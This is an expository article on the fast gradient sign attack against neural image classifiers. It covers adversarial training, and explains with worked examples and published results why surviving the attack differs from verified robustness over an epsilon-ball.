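# Proving that adversarially trained networks resist fast gradient sign attacks

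## The fast gradient sign attack and training against it

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an input to a trained classifier, usually an image, so that the classifier is likely to get it wrong. It changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, after a single calculation on the network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a quick way to generate adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ very little from ordinary ones but that a network misclassifies. They also trained networks on the altered images to make them more resistant, a practice called adversarial training. Researchers have often reported the accuracy of such networks under FGSM, or under a related attack, as their robustness. But such an attack tests only one altered copy of each image, while a proof of robustness has to cover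 every copy within the permitted change. Programs called verifiers can sometimes produce such a proof.

### Scores, margin, loss and gradient

A classifier takes a list of numbers x and returns one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, scaled between 0 and 1. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and the classes are the ten digits.

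The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the network sees an image of a 3 and gives 4.1 to "3", 3.6 to "8" and less to everything else, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means the network's answer is correct, so an attacker tries to push the margin below zero.

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds constants. Every layer but the last then applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the ReLUs, each score would be a single weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The ReLUs make the network piecewise linear, so each score follows one such formula only as long as no ReLU switches between its two cases.

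Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how bad the network's current answer is. The usual choice of loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how the loss changes with each weight, can also compute how it changes with each pixel. The result is the input gradient, which has one number per pixel. Where the number is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, and where it is negative, darkening the pixel does. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

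The attacker also needs a limit, or it could simply replace the image. Epsilon, written ε in formulas, is the largest change allowed in any single pixel, and the epsilon-ball around an image x is the set of all images x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Mathematicians call this the L-infinity ball, although it is shaped like a box. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) also require each pixel to stay in its valid range, here 0 to 1, and the same condition applies below. The set is too large to test by brute force. With 256 brightness levels and an epsilon of 0.1, every pixel of an MNIST image has at least 26 permitted values, which makes more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ images.

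### The FGSM formula and the reason for it

FGSM picks one image from the ball:

x′ = clip( x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)) )

Here θ denotes the network's weights, y the correct class, L the loss and ∇ₓL the input gradient. The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into +1 and each negative entry into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged, so a pixel with a tiny influence on the loss moves as far as a pixel with a large one. The clip operation sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The 2014 formula has no clipping; *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) includes it so that the result is always a valid image.

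FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because it approximates the loss as linear near x. Close to x, the loss changes by approximately the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixels, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel i and δᵢ is the change made to that pixel. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The sum then equals ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives FGSM this way, as the exact solution of the linearized problem. How well the attack works on the real network depends on how accurate the linear approximation is for changes of size up to ε.

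Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the harmful direction, the output moves by εmn. This effect grows with the number of inputs, so many invisible pixel changes in a large image can add up to a decisive change in the output. They hypothesized that neural networks are similar enough to linear models to share this weakness, since designers choose components such as ReLUs partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

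Their experiments fitted this account. On MNIST, FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network (a piecewise-linear relative of the ReLU network). But the attack's success is only indirect evidence for the explanation, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports direct measurements that contradict it.

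### The linear case, where FGSM is the worst case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the approximation is not an approximation at all. Write the margin as w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the signs are such that a positive value means the correct class. The loss rises as the margin falls, so FGSM moves each pixel against the sign of its weight. Pixel i then takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin, and altogether the margin falls by

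ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No other image in the ball can lower it further, because each pixel is already doing as much harm as its limit allows.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and classifies a three-pixel input correctly with a margin of 1. Suppose also that the pixel values are far enough from 0 and 1 that clipping has no effect. FGSM lowers the first pixel, raises the second and lowers the third. The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so the margin falls by 3.5 times epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.25 it falls by 0.875, to 0.125, and the classification is still correct. At 0.3 it falls by 1.05, to −0.05, and the classification is wrong. The margin reaches zero at an epsilon of 1/3.5, or about 0.286. For any smaller epsilon, this calculation proves that no perturbation in the ball can change the classification.

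If clipping takes effect, a pixel near the edge of its range moves by less than epsilon and reduces the margin by less. The clipped FGSM image is still the worst valid image, and clipping can only raise the threshold.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on real data, using a logistic regression model (a linear two-class classifier) that separates threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images with an epsilon of 0.25. Because the attack is exact for this model, no other attack with the same epsilon could have caused more errors.

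The argument does not hold for a network with ReLUs. The gradient is computed at x, but some ReLUs may switch between x and the edge of the ball, after which a different set of weighted sums applies. FGSM still returns a point in the ball, but it may not be the worst one.

### Projected gradient descent

An obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the update

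xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is a step size smaller than epsilon and Π moves any pixel that has left the epsilon-ball or the valid range back to the nearest permitted value. FGSM is the special case of one step of size epsilon from the original image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used the repeated version under the name "basic iterative method", starting from the original image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point in the ball instead, which lets the attacker run PGD many times and keep the best result. On MNIST they trained with an epsilon of 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01.

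PGD usually does more damage than FGSM, but it offers no guarantee either, because it climbs the loss and can stop at a local peak. To see how serious this is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, although the peaks lay far apart. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would find much higher losses. They conceded that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist where gradient methods do not reach them. A verifier has to rule out such peaks.

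### Training against the attacks

Mądry and colleagues stated the aim of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

minimize over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The perturbation δ can be any change of at most epsilon per pixel. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the most damaging change for the current weights, and in the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that limit the harm from that change. If the inner maximum were known to be small for an example, the network would be safe against every allowed change to that example, whichever attack produced it.

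In practice, adversarial training approximates the inner maximum by running FGSM or PGD on each example, replacing the original image with the altered one, and updating the weights as usual. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the negative gradient of the loss at a true inner maximum is a descent direction for the outer problem. ReLU networks do not satisfy the theorem's smoothness condition and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the justification in practice is their observation that the loss on attacked examples falls steadily during training.

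Whichever attack the trainer uses, the error is always in the same direction. The attack returns one permitted change, and the loss at that change cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. As Tjeng and colleagues put it, adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The bound may become very small while the worst-case loss stays large. (Only in the linear two-class case does FGSM close the gap. Adversarial training there amounts to ordinary training with every margin reduced by epsilon times the sum of absolute weights.)

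FGSM training and PGD training differ in how large this gap tends to be and in how much computation they need. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images, and its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. FGSM training needs one extra gradient calculation per training image, compared with 40 for the PGD setting that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. PGD training has since become the standard method, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), and researchers still study one-step training because PGD training needs so much computation.

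Training against a one-step attack can leave a network with little resistance to attacks that take many small steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a close relative of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With changes limited to 8 brightness levels out of 255, accuracy under the same one-step attack was 74.5%, compared with 27.2% for a network without adversarial training. When they applied the attack in many small steps, accuracy was only 3.0%, compared with 1.8%. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large epsilon showed no resistance to PGD, while for a small epsilon the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to be a reasonable training attack. Resistance can also disappear suddenly during a training run that had been going well. *SORA*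 (2026) describes this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, as a fall to 0% accuracy under PGD within a few epochs (passes through the training data).

Kurakin and colleagues found that some networks trained on FGSM images were more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, an effect they named label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute its changes, and they concluded that a network can learn to infer the label from the resulting pattern. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is less predictable.

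### Three measures of accuracy

Attack accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack. It depends on the attack as well as the network. For the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, with an epsilon of 0.3, it was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

Exact robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network correctly classifies every point in the surrounding epsilon-ball, and it does not depend on any attack. Because the ball includes the original input, exact robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. An FGSM accuracy above ordinary accuracy, as in label leaking, therefore cannot be a measure of exact robust accuracy.

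Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier has proved that the network classifies every point in the ball correctly. Many papers call it certified accuracy.

For the same network, test inputs and epsilon, the order is fixed:

verified accuracy ≤ exact robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

A proof that the network classifies every point in the ball correctly also covers the one point that the attack picks from it. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, describe attacks as over-estimating and verification as under-estimating the same quantity. Current work routinely relies on this ordering. For example, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses accuracy under PGD as an upper bound on what any verifier could achieve, though for balls defined by Euclidean distance.

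All three figures are known for one small network, a PGD-trained MNIST classifier with 400 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues determined, for every test image, whether a change within an epsilon of 0.1 could make the network misclassify it. The network's accuracy under PGD was 90.97%, but its exact robust accuracy was 90.26%, so PGD had missed a successful attack on about 70 of the 10,000 test images. The best earlier verifier had proved 84.59%, which left more than 500 robust images without a proof.

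A verifier is sound if every input it labels robust is in fact robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample.

Soundness makes verified accuracy a lower limit on robust accuracy, and completeness determines how far below the exact value it may lie. When an incomplete verifier fails on an image, either the network is not robust there or the method was too coarse to prove that it is. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that, with PGD-trained networks in particular, common incomplete verifiers fail on some inputs that complete ones can prove robust. A complete verifier with a time limit can also leave images undecided, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that hard cases often cannot be settled within a reasonable computing budget.

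## What a proof about the attack can claim

A claim that a network resists FGSM can be as narrow as a fact about one altered image or as broad as a theorem about a training method. Five versions need separating:

1. The endpoint claim: the network correctly classifies the FGSM image of one input x at one epsilon.
2. The line claim: it correctly classifies every FGSM image of x with a step size from 0 to epsilon. Without clipping, these images form a straight line segment.
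3. The ball claim: it correctly classifies every point in the epsilon-ball around x.
4. The region claim: it correctly classifies the FGSM image of every starting input in some region, where all the inputs belong to one class.
5. The training claim: a particular training procedure, applied to data from a stated distribution, yields networks for which the ball claim holds on almost all inputs.

Settling the endpoint claim takes one gradient calculation and one evaluation of the altered image. The ball contains the line and the line contains the endpoint, so a proof of the ball claim also proves the other two. Proving a narrower claim does not prove a broader one.

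The region claim implies the endpoint claim for each starting input, but not the line claim or the ball claim for any of them. A single ball claim with a larger radius implies the region claim. If every starting input lies within r of x in each coordinate, every FGSM image lies within r + ε of x, so a proof for the ball of radius r + ε covers all the images. The training claim implies that the ball claim holds with high probability for a randomly drawn input, but it doesn't identify the inputs for which the ball claim fails.

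### A correct endpoint with errors on the way

Consider a classifier with two classes and a single input x, whose margin is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x + 1) + 3 · ReLU(x − 0.6)

Let the starting input be x = 0 and epsilon be 1. The first ReLU then outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so the margin is 0.5. A small increase in x lowers the margin, so FGSM takes the full step to x = 1. The margin there is 1.5 − 2 + 1.2 = 0.7, which is higher than at the start, so the attack fails.

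A shorter step would have succeeded. As x rises from 0, the margin falls to zero at 0.5 and to −0.1 at 0.6. The second ReLU then switches on and the margin climbs, passing zero again at 0.65. The classifier is wrong for every x between 0.5 and 0.65, and all of these values are well within the permitted change.

FGSM training can produce this shape in real networks, because it trains them only on images at the full distance. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, link catastrophic overfitting to this restriction and note that accuracy under FGSM rises to 100% as accuracy under PGD collapses. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) measures the effect by cutting the FGSM perturbation to 20% and 60% of its length. Longer perturbations fooled the network more often than shorter ones before the failure,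 but less often afterwards. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows the same distortion in a plot of an FGSM-trained network's decision boundary.

### Checking every step size at once

Trying several step sizes takes little compute and can catch this failure, but it can miss an error that lies between two of them. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur present ExactLine, an algorithm that covers every point on a line segment. Every score is linear between the points where a ReLU switches, so the algorithm only has to find those points.

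ExactLine takes two endpoints, here the original image and the full-step FGSM image, and works through the network layer by layer:

1. It starts with the whole segment as a single piece and describes each point by its fractional distance from the original image, from 0 to 1.
2. At a layer of weighted sums, it computes the new values at the ends of each piece. Weighted sums turn a straight segment into another straight segment, so this layer adds no switching points.
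3. At a ReLU layer, it examines each unit in turn. If the unit's input runs from a at one end of a piece to b at the other, it reaches zero at the fraction a/(a − b) of the way along. When a and b have opposite signs, this point lies inside the piece, and the algorithm cuts the piece there.
4. It translates each cut back to the original segment. Linear maps preserve proportions, so a cut 40% of the way along a piece inside the network is also 40% of the way along the matching piece of the input segment. The next layer then receives the shorter pieces.

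The result is a list of points on the segment, with every score linear between consecutive points. The margins (the correct score minus each other score) are therefore linear there too, so each is lowest at one of the two points. If all the margins are positive at every point on the list, they are positive on the whole segment, which proves the line claim.

In the one-input example, the input to one ReLU, x + 1, runs from 1 to 2 and never reaches zero. The input to the other, x − 0.6, runs from −0.6 to 0.4 and crosses zero at x = 0.6, so the algorithm cuts the segment there. The margins at 0, 0.6 and 1 are 0.5, −0.1 and 0.7. The negative margin means that the network misclassifies the input at 0.6, a point that FGSM skipped.

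A ReLU layer with d units can cut each piece in at most d places, so l such layers produce at most (d + 1)ˡ pieces, or O(dˡ) in the paper's notation. Two layers of 100 units give at most 10,201 pieces, far fewer than the roughly 10⁶⁰ on/off combinations of their 200 ReLUs. The bound grows exponentially with depth, but in practice most ReLUs do not switch along a given line, and the program often finishes within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Very large ImageNet networks took over an hour, mainly because of their max-pooling layers.

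Clipping bends the path of FGSM images, because a pixel that reaches 0 or 1 stops changing while the others continue. The path is still a chain of straight segments, and ExactLine can process each of them separately.

### How linear networks are along FGSM lines

The same algorithm can directly test Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks are nearly linear. If a network were exactly linear between an image and its FGSM version, ExactLine would find a single linear piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined lines from test images to FGSM images that the network classified differently, and found that these lines crossed many pieces.

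They also compared the number of pieces per unit of distance along each FGSM line with the number along a line in a random direction. The tests covered MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. On one of these datasets, the median ratio of the FGSM count to the random count was 1.36 for an ordinarily trained network, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The median was 1.22 for PGD-trained networks and 0.98 for networks trained with DiffAI, a form of certified training, which includes a provable bound on the worst-case loss. For one image of a bird, a poster by Sotoudeh and Thakur gives 212.60 pieces per unit of distance in the FGSM direction and 129.46 in a random one.

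A network can have many linear pieces along the line and still be nearly linear, if their slopes are almost the same. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tests for this by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece, giving longer pieces more weight. The average error was above 250%, so a tangent plane at the image poorly describes these networks over the distance that FGSM travels.

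This rules out the near-linearity explanation in its original form, but it leaves open why FGSM works so often. The attack only needs the loss to rise overall in the chosen direction, which can happen even if most entries of the gradient change along the way. A guarantee requires stricter conditions. Dou, Osher and Wang (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, prove that an FGSM step never lowers the loss if no ReLU switches between the image and its altered version. For a network with one hidden layer, they show that no ReLU switches when epsilon is smaller than the smallest absolute ReLU input divided by the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit. ReLUs did switch on the lines that ExactLine measured, so the theorem does not cover the successful attacks there.

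Robustly trained networks were more linear than ordinary ones. For the same change in input, networks trained with PGD and especially with DiffAI crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces. In the bird example, the random line had 37.87 pieces per unit of distance in the DiffAI network. If excessive linearity caused adversarial examples, one would expect robust networks to be less linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or another factor produces both. Their comparison does not include FGSM-trained networks, and the result may not apply to them, since Kim and colleagues associate catastrophic overfitting with a highly curved loss surface.

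### A safe line inside an unsafe ball

Even a proof for the whole line covers only one direction out of many. Take a classifier with two inputs and the margin

m(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ − 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

Let the starting point be (0, 0) and epsilon be 1. The ReLU is off there, so the gradient of the margin is (−0.1, −0.1) and FGSM raises both inputs equally. Along this line x₁ − x₂ stays at zero, so the ReLU never switches on and the margin falls only from 1 to 0.8. The line claim is therefore true, but at the corner (1, −1) the ReLU's input is 1.5 and the margin is 1 − 3 = −2.

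The gradient at the start doesn't reflect this danger, because a ReLU that is off contributes nothing to it. PGD from the same starting point also misses the danger, because it follows the diagonal to (1, 1) and stays there. With a random start, PGD would reach the bad corner from about 28% of the square, the part where the ReLU is already on.

With two inputs, one could test all four corners of the ball. The ball around an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and testing them all could still miss the worst point, which can lie inside the ball. In the one-input example, the margin is lowest at 0.6, while both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 are safe.

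*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* includes cross-sections from two moments in a training run when no perturbation along the FGSM direction fooled the network. A test limited to that direction would have found no errors at those moments, even if perturbations in other directions fooled the network.

### FGSM failing for every starting input

The region claim is about the attack itself. With two classes, FGSM moves a starting input s to s − ε · sign(g(s)), where g is the gradient of the margin. Both s and the direction of the step can change across the region, so a proof of the claim has to bound the gradient's signs as well as the network's output.

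The one-input example shows that such a proof might establish little. From every starting input between −0.1 and 0.1, the full step of size 1 lands between 0.9 and 1.1, where the margin is at least 0.5. The region claim is therefore true for these starting inputs, even though the epsilon-ball around each one contains the same interval of misclassified inputs.

A verifier could approach the region claim in two stages. First, it would bound each entry of the gradient over all the starting inputs. If the bounds show that an entry's sign cannot change, FGSM always moves that pixel the same way. For the remaining pixels, the verifier would have to allow any change from −ε to ε. Second, it would bound the margin over all the resulting images. If every sign is certain, FGSM shifts the whole region by one fixed amount, and the second stage is an ordinary verification problem on the shifted region.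 If no sign is certain, the first stage does not help, and the verifier has to prove the larger ball claim with radius r + ε.

With more than two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum over the wrong classes. Each term is the probability the network gives that class, multiplied by the gradient of a score difference, which is the class's score minus the correct class's score. The sign of the loss gradient at a pixel is therefore certain if the derivative of this difference with respect to the pixel has the same sign for every wrong class.

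No published verifier appears to target FGSM in this way. Several bound gradients over a set of inputs, but for other purposes. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how two of them, ReluVal and FastLip, find the range of each ReLU's slope over the set and combine these ranges by the chain rule.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, obtain tighter bounds. They work with the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every score with respect to every input. In a ReLU network, it is a product of the weight matrices, with a factor of 1 for each ReLU that is on and 0 for each that is off. When a ReLU's input is exactly zero, where it has no derivative, they allow any factor from 0 to 1, which gives the Clarke Jacobian. Many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout an epsilon-ball.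 The difficulty comes from the unstable ReLUs, whose computed input bounds allow both positive and negative values within the ball.

For an unstable ReLU, the factor could be anything from 0 to 1, so multiplying a derivative J by it gives a value between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). Both limits bend at J = 0, so Shi and colleagues enclose them between the tightest possible straight lines. Simple arithmetic can then carry these straight-line bounds through the remaining layers. If the final bound is too loose, the program splits an unstable ReLU into its on and off cases and bounds each separately.

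They mainly aim to compute a local Lipschitz constant, the largest sum of absolute derivatives for any score at any point in the ball. Within the ball, no score can move further from its starting value than epsilon times this constant, just as a linear classifier's score can move no further than epsilon times the sum of its absolute weights. Computing the constant exactly is very slow. On synthetic data, an exact method took 16 seconds for a network with 32 units per hidden layer and did not finish within 1,000 seconds at 64 units.

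On MNIST, the upper bounds found by Shi and colleagues averaged 397 for a small fully connected network, compared with 1,091 for the earlier program RecurJac and 3,257 for multiplying the norms of the layers. For a four-layer convolutional network, the three figures were 5,459, 12,515 and 80,240. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, even their bound averaged more than a million. Bounds this wide would probably leave the signs of many derivatives undecided.

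The closest published result to the region claim is a proof of monotonicity, which also depends on the sign of a derivative. Shi and colleagues tested a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, varying one feature over all its values while holding the others fixed. They proved that the predicted confidence in a high income rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people, and with age for 40. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) treats the same property as an optimization problem, searching for an input that violates it or proving that none exists. A proof about FGSM would have to establish the signs for hundreds of pixels at once while all of them vary.

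The region claim is hard to prove, and it can hold for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Robust and Information-theoretically Safe Bias Classifier against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) builds a classifier from only the constant terms of a ReLU network's local linear formulas. The classifier's output does not change until a ReLU switches, so its derivative is zero and FGSM returns the input unchanged. FGSM therefore fails on every input that the classifier gets right. An attacker who ignores gradients and tries other nearby inputs may still find errors, so the paper limits its safety claim to gradient-based attacks.

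### Theorems about training procedures

A training claim needs a mathematical model of the data, because no procedure can guarantee robustness on arbitrary images. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, prove such a theorem for a model called sparse coding. Each input has the form

x = Mz + ξ

M is a fixed matrix whose d columns are features, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The hidden vector z gives the amount of each feature in the input, and ξ is random noise, which may be larger than the signal. The entries of z are independent and symmetric around zero. About k of the d entries are non-zero, where k is much smaller than d, and their absolute values are between 1/√k and 1. The correct class is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights of similar size.

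In this model, a linear classifier can be accurate on noiseless data, but tiny changes to all d features add up, so a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1/√d is enough to reverse its answer. A ReLU network can ignore features whose measured amount is below a threshold, which lets it withstand perturbations of length nearly 1/√k. With d = 10,000 and k = 28, these lengths are 0.01 and 0.19, leaving out constant factors.

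The network in the theorem has one hidden layer with slightly more than d pairs of smoothed ReLUs. Training changes only the weights into the hidden layer, while the ReLU thresholds follow a schedule set in advance. Ordinary training from random weights comes first, followed by adversarial training with the fast gradient method, which changes each input, within a set limit, in the way that increases the loss most according to the gradient. When the limit applies to each coordinate separately, this is FGSM, except that the method leaves an input unchanged if its gradient is almost zero.

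Allen-Zhu and Li prove results for perturbations limited by Euclidean length and for the epsilon-ball used here. The epsilon-ball version requires the row and column sums of M to grow more slowly than any power of d. It also requires k to lie between a small power of d and d^0.399. The conclusion has two parts, in which c₀ and c₁ are positive constants that can be as small as desired:

- After ordinary training, almost every input has an adversarial example within an epsilon of 1/k^(2 − c₁).
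- After adversarial training, almost no input has one within the larger epsilon of 1/k^(1.75 + 2c₀).

"Almost" means the share of exceptions tends to zero as d grows. The second part covers every perturbation in the ball, although training used only one computed perturbation per example.

In the proof, the network is fragile because of small impurities in its weights. Ordinary training gives many hidden units one dominant feature plus a faint mixture of nearly all the others. Natural inputs contain few features at a time, so the mixture hardly affects how the units respond to them, and ordinary training therefore doesn't remove it. A perturbation spread thinly over all the features activates the mixture strongly. Adversarial training includes such perturbations and removes the mixture, while changing the weights only slightly overall.

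Allen-Zhu and Li prove that training against any attack that satisfies a mild continuity condition makes the network resist that same attack on new inputs. They prove that it resists every change within the permitted ball only if the training attack is sufficiently good, as the fast gradient method is. If the attack is weak, the network could learn to resist it without removing all of the mixture.

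*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves a later result about networks adversarially trained from random weights. Each input consists of patches. A few contain a strong feature of the correct class, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak one, such as a texture. A perturbation of size epsilon can erase the weak features but is much too small to erase the strong ones. Ordinary training produces networks that rely on the weak features because there are so many of them. These networks are accurate on unaltered test data, but almost every test input has a point in the ball around it that they misclassify.

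The training attack takes a single step but differs from FGSM in that it moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient, up to a limit of epsilon. The attack therefore has little effect while the gradients are small, and the network begins by learning the weak features. As the network relies on them more, the attack grows strong enough to cancel them, and learning shifts to the strong features. In a simulation with one strong patch and 15 weak ones, accuracy under PGD stayed at zero for about 150 epochs and then began to rise. According to the theorem, for large enough inputs and with high probability, the trained network correctly classifies every point in the ball around every training example and around almost every new one.

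Neither theorem conflicts with the collapse of FGSM training in practice. Both assume a network with one hidden layer, a very small learning rate, data with a specified structure, and a dimension as large as the proof needs. They explain how training on single gradient steps can lead to robustness against every perturbation in the ball. They give no robustness figure for any particular image classifier, and Li and Li leave deeper networks and PGD training to future work.

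### Why verifiers prove the ball claim

The ball claim avoids most of these difficulties because it does not depend on the attack. It concerns only the network's scores on a fixed set of inputs, so a verifier can prove it by solving constraints or bounding the scores, without modelling the gradient's signs. The proof also requires no assumptions about where the data came from or how the network was trained. It covers every attack that stays within the ball, including FGSM at any step size up to epsilon, PGD with any number of restarts, and attacks not yet invented.

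A proof restricted to FGSM could also hold only because of a defect in the attack. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) identifies cases where FGSM and PGD fail because the loss is zero or the network is not differentiable at the relevant point, and adjusts the attacks to compensate. A theorem that the original FGSM fails on such a network could be correct and still not guarantee resistance to the adjusted version.

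However, the ball claim requires more than resistance to FGSM. It is false in both small examples above, even though FGSM fails on them. Given the two-input classifier, a complete verifier would return a counterexample such as (1, −1), which FGSM from the origin cannot reach at any step size.

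## When the attack finds the worst case and when it does not

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM returns the worst image in the epsilon-ball around x, so surviving the attack proves that the classifier labels every image in the ball correctly. The same can hold for a ReLU network if the ball is small enough that no ReLU switches on or off inside it. On larger balls, a network may survive FGSM because it is robust or because its gradient at x poorly predicts the loss elsewhere in the ball. FGSM training can produce either kind of network.

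### Balls on which the network is affine

An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Suppose that no ReLU changes phase anywhere in the ball around x, so that each one either passes its input on unchanged throughout the ball or outputs zero throughout it. Every score is then an affine function on the ball, and so is the difference between any two scores. Let mⱼ be the margin against one rival class j (the correct class's score minus the score of j), and let gⱼ be the gradient of mⱼ at x. For every permitted change δ,

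mⱼ(x + δ) = mⱼ(x) + gⱼ·δ

The worst case then follows as it did for the linear classifier, with the entries of gⱼ in place of the weights. The lowest margin in the ball is

mⱼ(x) − ε‖gⱼ‖₁

where ‖gⱼ‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute entries of gⱼ. The margin takes this value at x − ε·sign(gⱼ), which is the FGSM image when the attack uses −mⱼ as its loss. If the margin there is positive, the correct class outscores j on the whole ball. Repeating the calculation for every rival class, nine times for MNIST, settles the ball claim.

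With two classes, ordinary FGSM is enough, because the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls whenever the margin m rises. The attack therefore moves in the same direction whether it is raising the loss or lowering the margin.

The proof also needs evidence that no ReLU changes phase, which running the attack does not provide. For a network with one hidden layer, Dou and colleagues' threshold is sufficient, because the inequality behind it holds for every point in the ball, not only for the FGSM image. Their extension to deeper networks is wrong because it divides the ReLU inputs of each layer by that layer's weights alone, ignoring any amplification in earlier layers. For example, suppose a network's first layer multiplies the inputs 1 and 0.9 by 10, and its second layer subtracts the second result from the first. The ReLU input in the second layer is 10 − 9 = 1, so the formula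 permits any epsilon below 0.5. But lowering the first input by 0.05 and raising the second by 0.05 brings the ReLU input to zero. A safe formula divides by the product of the largest absolute weight sums of all layers up to that point, here 10 × 2, which gives the correct threshold of 0.05.

At the values of epsilon that researchers usually test, some ReLU probably switches in most balls, since Sotoudeh and Thakur found many linear pieces even along single lines. Even then, FGSM on the margin reaches the margin's lowest point if every entry of gⱼ is non-zero at x and never takes the opposite sign elsewhere in the ball. Under this weaker condition, moving any pixel in its harmful direction never raises the margin, whatever values the other pixels have. Proving the condition requires bounds on the gradient over the whole ball, such as those of Shi and colleagues.

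### Three classes and the cross-entropy loss

With three or more classes, ordinary FGSM can miss the worst case even if the scores are exactly affine. Consider a model with one input x and two rival classes, A and B, whose margins are

m_A = 3 − 3.2x and m_B = 1 + 0.95x

Let the starting input be 0 and epsilon be 1.

| x | Margin against A | Margin against B | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
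| −1 | 6.2 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 1.95 | 0.86 |

At the starting input, the model gives B a probability of 26% and A only 3.5%. The gradient of the loss weights each rival by its probability. Raising x lowers the margin against A at a rate of 3.2, but this adds only 0.11 to the slope of the loss because A's weight is small. It raises the margin against B at a rate of 0.95, which contributes −0.25. The slope is therefore about −0.13, so FGSM moves to x = −1. The attack fails because both margins are positive there, even though the model misclassifies x = 1.

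PGD from the same starting input also ends at x = −1. With a random start, it finds the error only if it starts above about 0.19, which is true of 41% of the ball. FGSM aimed at the margin against A reaches x = 1 in one step.

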